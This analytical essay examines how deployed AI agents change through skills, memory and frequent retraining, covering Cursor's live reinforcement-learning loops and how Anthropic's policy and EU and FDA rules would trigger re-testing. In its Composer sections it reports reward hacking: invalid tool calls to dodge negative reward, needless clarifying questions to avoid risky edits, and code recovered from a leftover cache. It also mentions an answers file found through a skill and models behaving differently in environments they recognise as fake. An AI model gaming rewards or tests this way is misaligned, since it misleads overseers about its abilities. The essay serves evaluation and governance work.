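How much a skill helps also depends on who writes it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) gave agents skills that people had written for a general class of problem and that didn't contain the answers to the test tasks. Across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness, these skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In a separate test on three of the combinations, agents wrote their own skills before starting and did 8 to 12 points worse than with no skills. Sometimes the agent solving the task never found the skills, and sometimes the skills stated wrong information as if it were certain.

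That is a stricter test than MetaClaw's, because the agents had no earlier failures to learn from. *FinSkillBench* (2026) also found little benefit from self-written skills in finance tasks, but notes that they may still help if an agent keeps, tests and corrects them over many tasks. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), agents did better with self-written skills than with none, though human-written skills worked better still.

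### Changing facts: retrieval or new weights?

A fact that is true when an agent saves it can be false a month later. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, used a benchmark of dated evidence about real events to compare retrieval, in which a model looks up stored documents before it answers, with training the new facts into the model's weights. Ordinary retrieval and several of the training methods struggled, with problems that included forgetting and inconsistent accounts of what was true when. The researchers propose a form of retrieval that needs no extra training and arranges the evidence by how each event developed.

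Retrieval has trouble with changed facts because it usually searches by similarity of meaning. "The office is in Leeds" and "The office is in York" are very similar, but only one can be current. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), a draft from the maker of a memory product, reports that a common similarity measure scored 0.59 at telling contradictions from repetitions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The product instead stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, and retires the old value when a new one contradicts it. The maker has an interest in this result, but the office example shows the same difficulty.

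On this evidence neither approach clearly wins on accuracy, although outdated records are easier to correct than weights.

### How stored text affects the rate of change

An agent that stores text can adapt in the few seconds it takes to write a note. The note outlasts the session, unlike anything AdA learned within an episode, and an operator can copy it to thousands of assistants. Skills also work with different models, because they are ordinary files. A company can give its next release the library that the previous one built up, which makes it harder to tell how much better the new model itself is.

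An agent may not use a note even when it is in the prompt. In a pilot for *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents with the right fact in their context failed to act on it 45% to 53% of the time.

Evaluators can read an agent's notes and skills and switch them off, which is a great advantage of storing them as text. In *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out rules for switching them off properly. Each run starts with a new session, workspace and memory store, shares no history or cache with other runs, and leaves nothing behind for later ones. The researchers plan to test agents with memory on and off, and with no skills, hand-picked skills or a whole library to search, but have not published results yet. Filling the memory with realistic content is harder than switching it off.

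Deleting a note may not undo its effects. Wang and colleagues point out that a wrong lesson influences the agent's later attempts, and that the agent can relearn the lesson from the records of those attempts. MetaClaw also trains its weights on attempts made with skills in the prompt, so a tester who empties the skill library after an update won't get back the agent from release day.

### One skill, private or shared

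A hypothetical example shows how much sharing skills can matter. Suppose 100 people each give their assistant the same kind of task once a week. An assistant succeeds 20% of the time without the right skill and 90% of the time with it. Each week, an assistant that lacks the skill has a 4% chance of writing it.

If each assistant keeps its skills private, the expected share of users who have the skill after $n$ weeks is $1 - 0.96^n$. If all 100 share one library, the chance that it contains the skill is $1 - 0.96^{100n}$.

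| Time | Average success, private skills | Expected success, shared library |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| After 1 week | 22.8% | 88.8% |
| After 4 weeks | 30.5% | 90.0% |
| After 26 weeks | 65.8% | 90.0% |

Sharing makes the change far faster but doesn't raise the maximum success rate. After 26 weeks of private learning, the average success rate is 65.8%, but no single assistant performs at that level. About 65 people have an assistant that succeeds 90% of the time, and the other 35 still have one that succeeds 20% of the time. An evaluator who retested a single assistant could get either result.

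Harmful skills spread in the same way. If each assistant has a 0.1% chance per week of writing one, about 2.6% of users will have one after 26 weeks of private learning. With a shared library and no checks, there is a 93% chance that every user will have one. A skill can also be correct for one user and wrong for another. For example, MetaClaw's +08:00 rule would introduce errors at a company in London.

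Adding skills to a library can also make an agent perform worse. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, discusses an experiment in which researchers started with small sets of skills that all helped, then enlarged them to 202 skills. The pass rate fell by 21 percentage points. The review treats this as a case study rather than the typical effect, because the researchers had selected cases where every original skill was useful.

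*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a shared skill library with eight simulated users over six days. During the day, the users' agents worked on benchmark tasks. At night, a language model proposed changes to the skills. The system then ran the old and new versions on that day's tasks and added only the changes that did better to the library. Scores rose by 6 to 12 points in the four reported categories.

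Part of that rise is probably luck. In the safety category, the score stayed at 24% through three nights of accepted changes. It then rose to 32% after a night with no new skill, because the same library happened to score higher on a retest. About 4.5 of the 12 points gained in search tasks came the same way. The reported scores also can't fall, because each day carries forward the best result so far.

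### New abilities and saved effort

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) makes a distinction about reinforcement learning that also applies to skills. An update expands a system's capabilities if the system can now solve a problem that it would never have solved before, however often it tried. An update that makes the system more reliable at problems it could already solve only improves its efficiency.

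Suppose an agent solves a task in 10% of attempts, which gives it a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. It saves its solution as a skill and then succeeds 90% of the time. The skill has spared it from rediscovering a solution it could already find. This is the usual result when a model writes a skill from its own success without outside help.

A skill is more likely to add an ability when it contains something the model couldn't have worked out, such as an expert's unpublished method or a company's private rule. In *SkillsBench*, human-written skills raised pass rates from 42.0% to 70.8% on natural science tasks and from 29.5% to 48.4% on seven cybersecurity tasks. Li and colleagues gave each agent only three attempts per task, so with more attempts the agents may have solved some of the newly solved tasks without skills. Evaluators should still take the gain seriously,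 because anyone who can install a skill in a released agent can get the gain without training a model.

A skill can also raise a score without improving the agent. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, an updated skill included an instruction to search nearby folders, where the agent found a file called gt_boxes.json. In object-detection tasks like this one, "gt" usually stands for "ground truth", so the file may have contained the correct answers.

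For long tasks, the difference between ability and efficiency matters less. If a task has ten steps and an agent gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts. If saved skills raise its success rate on each step to 95%, it completes the task about 60% of the time, although it has learned no new steps. A tester who ran the original agent on the whole task a hundred times would probably have seen no successes, even though testing the steps separately would have shown that it could already do each of them.

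## Cursor's coding models, retrained on user feedback every few hours

MetaClaw updates its weights only when its user is asleep or away. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has retrained commercial models on pooled feedback from all their users and released new versions several times a day. Nearly all the public evidence about this comes from the company, which SpaceX bought in August 2026. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the editor was renamed Grok Build on November 30.

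### How Tab learned to make fewer suggestions

Cursor's completion model, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit every time they type a character or move the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, which gives Cursor a lot of data on what users accept and reject.

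Jain explains the training with a simplified reward. Suppose Tab should show a suggestion only if users have at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted earns an average reward of 0.15. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15 on average, so the model does better by showing nothing in that case. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether the model can jump to another place in the code and suggest more.

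In 2022, GitHub's Copilot handled the same problem with a separate filter, which looked at 11 features, such as the programming language, and hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor changed the weights of Tab itself, using a policy gradient method:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, R(s,a)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is the model's action, $R$ is the reward for that action, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ takes it. Each update makes actions with a positive reward more likely and those with a negative reward less likely.

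The formula holds only for actions the current model chose. After an update, the existing data come from an older model, so Cursor has to release the updated model and collect new responses before the next step. In September 2025, this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if users accepted 25 of the old model's 100 suggestions, they would accept about 25 of the new model's 79 and reject 54 instead of 75. Fewer unwanted suggestions make it easier to concentrate, but they are weak evidence that Tab can now write code that it couldn't write before.

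### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is a larger model that works as an agent, reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described how Cursor had extended the kind of training it used for Tab to Composer.

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights, to users.
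2. The editor records how users respond, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. The training software calculates how to adjust all the weights and produces a new checkpoint.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint on a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint, and the cycle starts again.

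The whole process takes about five hours. Users get these checkpoints through Auto, a setting that leaves the choice of model to Cursor.

Cursor does most of Composer's training in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues say that the computer is fairly easy to simulate but the person directing the agent is not, and live training avoids this problem by using real people. Cursor's Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell that it is in a fake environment and behaves differently there. An outside evaluator's test environment could presumably have the same effect.

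Most of the five hours presumably goes on collecting responses, training and testing. Moving the new weights to users' servers probably takes little of it. For the simulated training of Composer 2, the next version, Cursor and its infrastructure supplier Fireworks had to copy a model of about one terabyte between distant data centres. They sent only the changes, which could be 20 times smaller. This usually took less than a minute, plus a pause of about 30 seconds to swap the weights. Live training uses the same technology.

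### What the A/B tests measured

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which compare users of one version with users of another. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and latency (the delay before a response) fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no starting values or margins of error. If 80% of edits had stayed in the code before, a relative increase of 2.28% would raise that to 81.8%, or 18 more edits per thousand.

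These are product outcomes, which can improve without any gain in ability. Lower latency isn't a coding ability, and faster answers alone may make users less dissatisfied. The share of edits that persist also depends on which edits the model attempts. Suppose users bring 80 easy tasks, where 90% of edits persist, and 20 hard ones, where 40% do. Then 80 of the 100 edits persist. If the model stops editing on five of the hard tasks, 78 of 95 edits persist, or 82.1%. That is a relative increase of 2.6%, even though the model has done less useful work. Composer did learn to avoid risky edits at one point, though there is no evidence that this affected the A/B results.

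The post also doesn't give the number of cycles behind the improvement, so we can't tell how long it took. Ten five-hour cycles take about two days, and 200 take about six weeks, so the possible rates of improvement differ by a factor of at least 20. Five hours is also the shortest interval Cursor reports, not an average. A model updated every five hours has 864 opportunities to change in 180 days, but the number of updates doesn't show how much it changed.

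The jump to the next release is easier to see. xgabriel (2026), a developer writing about Composer 2, reports that it scored 61.3 on CursorBench, up from 44.2 for the previous release, Composer 1.5. The article wrongly says that Cursor trained Composer 2 from scratch, so it isn't the most reliable source. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining to improve the model's knowledge and coding ability, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning.

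### How Composer exploited its rewards

A model trained by reward may learn to earn it in ways its designers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. In live training, the model can exploit every step that turns users' behaviour into a number. Jackson and colleagues report two cases.

Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands. At first, Cursor discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't say how Cursor noticed the problem.

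Cursor describes the broken calls as deliberate, but the policy gradient formula can explain them without assuming that the model intended them. A failed attempt with a negative reward becomes less likely. Since the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, the others become more likely, including broken calls. Cursor had discarded the examples with broken calls, so those calls never received a negative reward that would have made them less likely again.

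In the other case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but this reward favoured them even when they were unnecessary, and would have made the editing rate fall steeply if left unchanged. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the rate.

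Tab also gets a reward of zero when it shows no suggestion. This works because showing nothing is often the best response to a keystroke, but someone who asks an agent to fix a bug usually wants an edit. As with refusals, an evaluator could mistake the agent's extra questions for a loss of ability.

Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are less likely to succeed in live training, because real users notice when the model isn't helping, and each attempted hack works like a bug report. This is plausible for broken calls and endless questions, but less convincing for an edit that looks fine and causes trouble three months later. Developers can also catch hacks in simulated training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a simulated task in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program, and it recovered part of the missing code from a leftover cache file. Cursor found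 this with automated monitoring tools.

### What the loop needs

The loop needs heavy traffic because its signal is noisy. By a standard calculation, Cursor would need about 7,500 edits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 81.8% in the share of edits that persist. If 100 cycles had contributed equally to that rise, detecting the effect of one cycle would take 10,000 times as many edits, or about 75 million per group, which few products could collect in five hours.

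Simulated training gets more information from each task than live training does. Fireworks' Dmytro Dzhulgakov says in the podcast that a simulation can try the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, whereas the model gets only one attempt with a live user. Bad attempts also do more harm when a customer sees them. So the model has to be good before live training begins, or nobody will use it and there will be no feedback. Cassano calls live training "pretty inefficient" for now, and Dzhulgakov compares it to the cherry on top.

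Feedback also has to arrive quickly. Composer usually gets a response within an hour of suggesting an edit, which fits easily into a five-hour cycle. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for several hours before returning to the user, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because the user would be judging a finished piece of work. Cassano says Cursor was trying to shorten the cycle but would eventually have to lengthen it because agents will work for longer. In October 2026 the company launched Projects, which it says can keep context over months of work and delegate tasks to thousands of subagents, according to *Cursor lance Projects en version bêta*. A reward that arrives at the end of a project that long would come too late for a five-hour cycle.

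A late reward is also harder to learn from, because it doesn't show which of several hundred steps went wrong. Cursor partly addresses this in Composer 2.5's simulated training. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, the training software adds a reminder of the available tools at that point and records how the model's probabilities change. It then trains the model to produce those probabilities without the reminder. This gives the model feedback on that step as well as on the whole task.

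Retraining a model this often also requires control of its weights. Composer 2 and 2.5 both start from Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot AI made available to download, so Cursor could retrain them. Cursor's editor also offers models from Anthropic and Google, but Cursor has no comparable access to their weights. Two colleagues using the same editor could therefore have quite different evaluation problems, because one might use a model that changes several times a day and the other a model that only its provider can update.

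Finally, future tasks have to resemble the ones used in training. Live training meets this condition well, because the model learns from the same people and codebases that the next version will serve, so training and use share what Baxter calls an environment. Cursor was also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would make the match closer but the results less informative about other work. Training on users' coding work could still improve some dangerous abilities. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay on CodeBot describes a hypothetical case in which the assistant gets better at exploiting software flaws because security researchers legitimately discuss them with it.

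### Later releases and other companies

It is unclear whether Cursor still runs the loop. In an interview recorded a couple of weeks after Composer 2's launch, Cassano said that the company was updating a model every few hours. In May, Cursor attributed Composer 2.5's gains to more training, harder simulated tasks (25 times as many synthetic ones as for Composer 2) and new methods such as the reminders. In *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July, it described a model built with SpaceXAI, and said that Composer 2.5 would remain available and that more models of its size would follow. A post on Cursor's forum in August still recommended Composer for everyday coding. In these announcements, Cursor neither mentions updates from live users nor says that they have stopped.

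User data also affects models more slowly, through the training of new releases. Grok 4.5 was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including interactions between developers and agents. A programmer's interactions with an agent in spring can therefore affect a model released in summer, even if no model is being retrained on live feedback.

Cursor also acknowledged in the Grok 4.5 announcement that an earlier copy of its own code had accidentally entered the training data, giving the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor reported this only for Grok 4.5 and removed the data for later models. But Composer's checkpoints had to pass CursorBench, among other tests, and a similar leak in Composer's training data could hide a regression.

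Other companies have claimed or sold something similar, with less detail. BASENOR's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports Elon Musk's February announcement that xAI's Grok 4.20 would improve every week from use and feedback. According to BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, the second beta arrived two weeks after the first, with five targeted improvements. These could be ordinary product updates, and without a technical account it is impossible to tell how much the model learned from users.

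A start-up called Trajectory sells this kind of retraining as a service. Inc. Russia reports that customers connect an openly available model to their product, collect data on how well it works, and let the platform retrain it automatically under human control. Customers include Harvey, which uses the service for contract analysis, and Rogo, which uses it for company valuation. A bad contract clause may take years to cause a dispute, so Harvey probably depends on lawyers' early judgements, whereas Cursor can see whether users keep an edit. Inc. Russia gives no update frequency or measured gains.

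### When general assistants will learn from use

Researchers disagree about how soon general assistants will keep learning in this way, and about how much it matters. Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn* sets out the main positions. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, had called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and a major bottleneck to truly general intelligence, and he didn't expect anyone to solve the problem within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the problem might be easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

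In the CodeBot essay, also from January 2026, Barez judged that continual learning at scale was still "pretty far by AI timelines" for frontier models. By 2025 Tab was already learning much as CodeBot does, but it is a small model with one narrow job, so it doesn't contradict that judgment. Composer is harder to reconcile with Barez's claim, because Composer 2 has a trillion parameters, of which it uses 30 billion at a time. If Cassano was describing updates to that model, size alone doesn't prevent frequent retraining. Retraining a general assistant this way would still be harder, because it would require judging millions of unrelated conversations, many of which give no sign of whether the answer was right.

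Douglas's forecast is hard to score because he didn't define "satisfying", but by the end of November the public evidence for it was mainly experiments. In October, Google researchers described a method with a "sleep" phase, in which a model moves recent information into newly activated weights and then trains on examples it generated. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reports that the model lost almost none of its earlier languages when it learned new ones in sequence. Google presented this as research, not as a product feature.

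Two other results from November have similar limits. Synapse, a method from Georgia Tech, taught Google's Gemma 3 about invented future events with 79.1% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for another method, but Inc. Russia notes that nobody has tested it as a continuous system for real news. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that edited some of them directly. The model's best edit raised accuracy on held-out maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

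On this evidence, Barez's judgement has held up better than Douglas's forecast. Patel was right that the problem would remain, but the evidence from 2026 gives less support to the idea that it holds back overall progress. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that the model scored 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0, up from 40.4% for Grok 4.6, and 37.6% on a test of long terminal tasks, up from 20.3%. The company attributes the improvement to a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning on harder tasks. This fits the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's view, quoted in Transformer, that language models could transform the world without continual learning. Patel could fairly reply that a better release still doesn't learn a particular job the way a new employee does.

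## When developers and regulators require a changed model to be tested again

Cursor itself chose which tests a new Composer checkpoint had to pass, and it used them to look for regressions. A checkpoint that had become much better at breaking into computers would probably have passed. Safety policies are supposed to catch that kind of change by specifying when a developer must reassess a model. The main policies seem to assume that models change in occasional large steps, so applying them to a system that updates every five hours takes some work.

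### Fourfold growth or six months

Anthropic first published its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks in September 2023. The policy names capability thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Under the versions in force until February 2026, Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards unless evaluations showed that a model was well below each threshold.

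Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, has a precise rule for when to repeat the evaluations. Anthropic would first run a preliminary assessment of new models and, as needed, existing ones. A comprehensive assessment followed if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. This meant that at least one of two conditions held:

- The model's effective compute, as measured by automated tests in risk-relevant domains, had grown at least fourfold.
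- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of eliciting abilities had accumulated.

The officer responsible for the policy could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time.

Effective compute expresses a model's improvement as an equivalent increase in the computing power used to train it. If a model improves as much on the relevant tasks as it would have with four times the training computing power, its effective compute has grown fourfold. Better algorithms can therefore raise effective compute without extra hardware. Anthropic had no similar measure for gains from prompting, tools and fine-tuning, so it used calendar time for those instead.

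Suppose a coding assistant updates every five hours, and each update raises its effective compute by a fraction $g$. It reaches fourfold growth after

$$n = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(1+g)}$$

updates. If $g$ is 1%, that takes 140 updates, or 29 days. If $g$ is 0.1%, it takes nearly ten months, so the six-month condition applies first. The two conditions coincide at about 0.16% per update.

Anthropic might not have noticed the fourfold growth, because it planned to track effective compute during pretraining. Gains from later user feedback would show up only if someone ran the automated tests on later checkpoints.

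The last fully tested version was a good choice of baseline, however. Suppose each update adds 0.05 points to a test score and the test can reliably detect only gains of two points. A developer who compares each checkpoint with the previous one will never detect a gain, although the score rises by 43 points in 180 days. The gain becomes detectable after 40 updates, or just over eight days, if the developer compares each checkpoint with the last fully tested version instead.

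### Why Anthropic gave up testing every three months

The first version of the policy set an interval of three months between evaluations. In a review of its first year, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that the delay improved them because staff had more time to bring out the model's abilities. Some evaluations still lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or sampling several answers and keeping the best. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

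Testing less often but more carefully works well for a model that changes slowly. Suppose a rushed quarterly test underestimates a system by ten points, while a careful half-yearly test gets it right. If the system gains two points a month, the quarterly result is 16 points too low just before the next test, and the half-yearly result is 12 points too low. If it gains five points a month, the errors are 25 and 30 points, so the quarterly test is better. The errors are equal at about 3.3 points a month.

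### From evaluations to Risk Reports

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and version 3.1 (2026) no longer has the fourfold rule. Instead, the company promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its threat models, its evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, its safeguards, and its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the remaining risk.

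A Risk Report must document evaluations of every model it covers, but the policy sets no limit on how old those evaluations can be. Anthropic also promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, which may well lead to new tests. But a September report could meet the policy's written requirements while relying on tests of a snapshot from March.

The July 2026 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, allows more delay than version 3.1. Under version 3.1, a report covered all the models that were public when it came out. Under version 3.4, a report has a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication and may leave out later developments. Anthropic explains that this makes it easier to be thorough without adding last-minute changes. A system that updates every five hours would update 144 times in 30 days. If the next report comes six months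 later, the newest state that the previous report had to cover can be about seven months old by then, or roughly 1,000 updates behind.

Two events require an analysis between reports:

- Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.
- Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those models, either from automated research or from high-stakes misalignment (roughly, a model acting against its developers' intentions in ways that could do serious damage). It then has 30 days to publish.

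Again, Anthropic has to publish an analysis, which may or may not involve new tests. Both rules also depend on Anthropic's own judgement of what counts as significant, whereas version 2.2 set a numerical threshold. The first rule applies when Anthropic deploys a model. A new release clearly counts as a deployment, but it is unclear from the policy whether a checkpoint that replaces another after five hours would. A model's memory store filling up almost certainly wouldn't count.

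In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund welcome the Risk Reports because they cover internal models and explain why the company decided to proceed, but object that the new arrangements still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic has to bring in an outside reviewer only if a report both covers a "highly capable" model, which is a very high bar, and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to request an outside review. About once a year, a third party checks compliance with only the policy's main procedures, so it could confirm that a report came out on time without checking whether the tests behind it were still valid.

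### The EU Code's rules

The EU's AI Act places separate obligations on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who can meet them by following a voluntary Code of Practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the obligations took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect a year later.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers models with "systemic risk". The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to apply to 5 to 15 companies. A smaller company's product can therefore learn from its users every few hours without being covered by these rules.

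Companies that sign the Code accept two levels of testing. Throughout a model's life, they run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that they themselves choose and justify. The Code suggests defining trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computing power a model uses to answer) or affordances (including the model's access to tools). These tests don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluation. If the results are worrying, the company has to look more closely or run a full risk assessment.

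A full assessment identifies the risks, analyses them with rigorous evaluations and other evidence, decides whether they are acceptable and, if not, adds safeguards and starts again. The company must complete one before releasing the model and report the results to the EU's AI Office in a Model Report. Afterwards it must do so again, and update the report, whenever it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The Code gives five examples:

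- One of the conditions that the company itself listed as invalidating its case has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more inference compute.
- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
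- New developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially wrong, for instance because evaluation methods have improved.

If the company deliberately changes the model and the change triggers an update, the company must finish the assessment and the report before the changed version goes on the market. If it discovers a change later, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish them.

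A company must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. This is closer to a new evaluation than Anthropic's Risk Report is, because the company must first do a full assessment, though it can reuse any parts of earlier assessments that remain appropriate.

The six-month rule has three exceptions. A company can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The first exception makes sense for a frozen model, but a company whose model keeps learning would have to test the model to show that the exception applies.

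Under the third exception, a reference model must itself have gone through the full assessment, unless it was released before the Code. The comparison therefore goes back to a tested version, as it did in Anthropic's version 2.2. If each checkpoint could serve as the reference for the next, many small gains could add up, because the Code disregards minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.

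A bigger gap is that the six-month rule covers only a company's most capable models. Once a newer model replaces an older one in that group, only the trigger rules apply to the older model, even though it may still have millions of users and still be learning from them.

### Whether frequent updates, memory or private weights would count

A developer that retrains a model every five hours changes it deliberately each time. If every update were material, the developer would have to complete a full assessment before each release. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In those roughly four weeks, the model would otherwise have been updated 134 times, so live training at this speed would be impossible.

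The Code seems best read as requiring a company that plans 864 updates in six months to assess the whole series before it starts. The company would argue that no single update is material, which is usually true, but the Code also covers capabilities that "will change materially", and the company presumably expects the updates to add up to a material change. The Code has no explicit rule for adding up small changes, but its requirement to be interpreted in line with its purpose supports this reading.

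Memory is harder to place. The Code applies to models and not to AI systems, but companies are supposed to take foreseeable surrounding software into account. The answer depends on who adds the memory and when:

- If a developer adds memory to its own assistant, it makes a deliberate change to what the model can use. If the change is material, the assessment has to come before the launch.
- If the memory then fills up over several months, there is no further decision to assess. The Code requires developers to monitor their models inside their own products, so a resulting gain in ability can trigger an update. Someone first has to notice it and judge it material.
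- If a customer builds a memory store around the model, the developer sees only the notes that reach the prompt. But its evaluations have to match the way it expects people to use the model, including the tools and software that they already use with similar models. A typical memory store should therefore have been part of the release-day tests.
- If someone downloads the weights and trains an adapter at home, the developer gets no signal at all. Its monitoring might pick up an adapter that the person publishes, because the Code's suggested methods include watching software repositories and forums.

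The Code relies on evaluators to anticipate home-made adapters. They must be as skilled at eliciting the model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it, and the Code mentions fine-tuning as one technique. A developer that follows this properly would try something like Akyürek's test-time training on dangerous tasks before releasing any weights.

The Code also lists "capabilities to adaptively learn new tasks" among the possible sources of systemic risk. A company could therefore treat a model's fast learning as a reason for concern on release day, even if its first scores are low.

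### Changes approved in advance

Regulators can also review changes before they happen, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medical devices, including software that uses machine learning. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they could bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Changes outside the plan go through the normal process.

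For example, the plan for a hypothetical program that flags possible strokes on brain scans might let the manufacturer retrain it on new scans from the same types of scanner. Each new version must find at least 90% of strokes and correctly clear at least 85% of healthy patients, on test scans that the manufacturer never uses for training. A version that scores 92% and 86% can be released the same day, but one that scores 95% and 83% can't, even though it finds more strokes. A version for children needs a new application, whatever its scores.

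The EU AI Act has a parallel provision in Article 43(4) for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but not for general-purpose models as such. High-risk systems have to pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market, and another after any "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

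This approach suits frequent updates much better than a rule that applies only after a material change. Agreeing on tests and limits is slow but happens only once, and each update then only has to pass automated tests. Cursor's cycle already had a place for these tests between training and release.

Such a plan would be hard to write for a general assistant, though. Stroke software has one job, which a collection of scans can represent quite well. A coding assistant's users bring new kinds of work all the time, and a limit can only catch changes on the tasks in the test set. The plan for the stroke software sets minimum scores because the danger is that the software gets worse. A plan for a general assistant would also need maximum scores for tasks such as finding exploitable flaws in other people's software.

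The EU Code already contains parts of such a plan. In its Model Report, a company must list the foreseeable conditions under which its case for safety would no longer hold. It must also describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. If the company stated those safety conditions as numerical limits and tested every update against them, it would have something close to a change control plan, except that no regulator would have approved the limits.

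### How large a margin between tests needs to be

A score just below a danger threshold is little comfort if the system can improve before anyone tests it again. The safety margin is the distance that a test result must keep from the threshold. It has to cover errors in the test as well as any improvement before the developer can react. If the system improves at a steady rate, the condition is

$$s + u + r\,(I + E + R) < T$$

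Here $s$ is the measured score, $u$ is the amount by which the test underestimates the system, $r$ is the improvement per day, and $T$ is the threshold. $I$ is the number of days between the starts of two tests, $E$ is the number of days an evaluation takes, and $R$ is the number of days the developer needs to respond.

Suppose the assistant scores 30%, the test underestimates it by 5 points, and it gains 0.1 points a day. With 180 days between tests, 28 days for the evaluation and 14 for the response, it could gain another 22 points and reach about 57% before the developer acts. A score of 30% therefore wouldn't rule out the assistant crossing a 50% threshold in that time.

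Improvement may also come early. With five-hour cycles, $k$ = 1% and a ceiling of 60%, the assistant in the toy calculation at the start would pass the 50% threshold after 110 updates, or about 23 days. A 28-day evaluation that started on release day would produce its reassuring result after the live system had crossed the threshold. If the ceiling were 45%, the system would never cross it, so no margin for speed would be needed.

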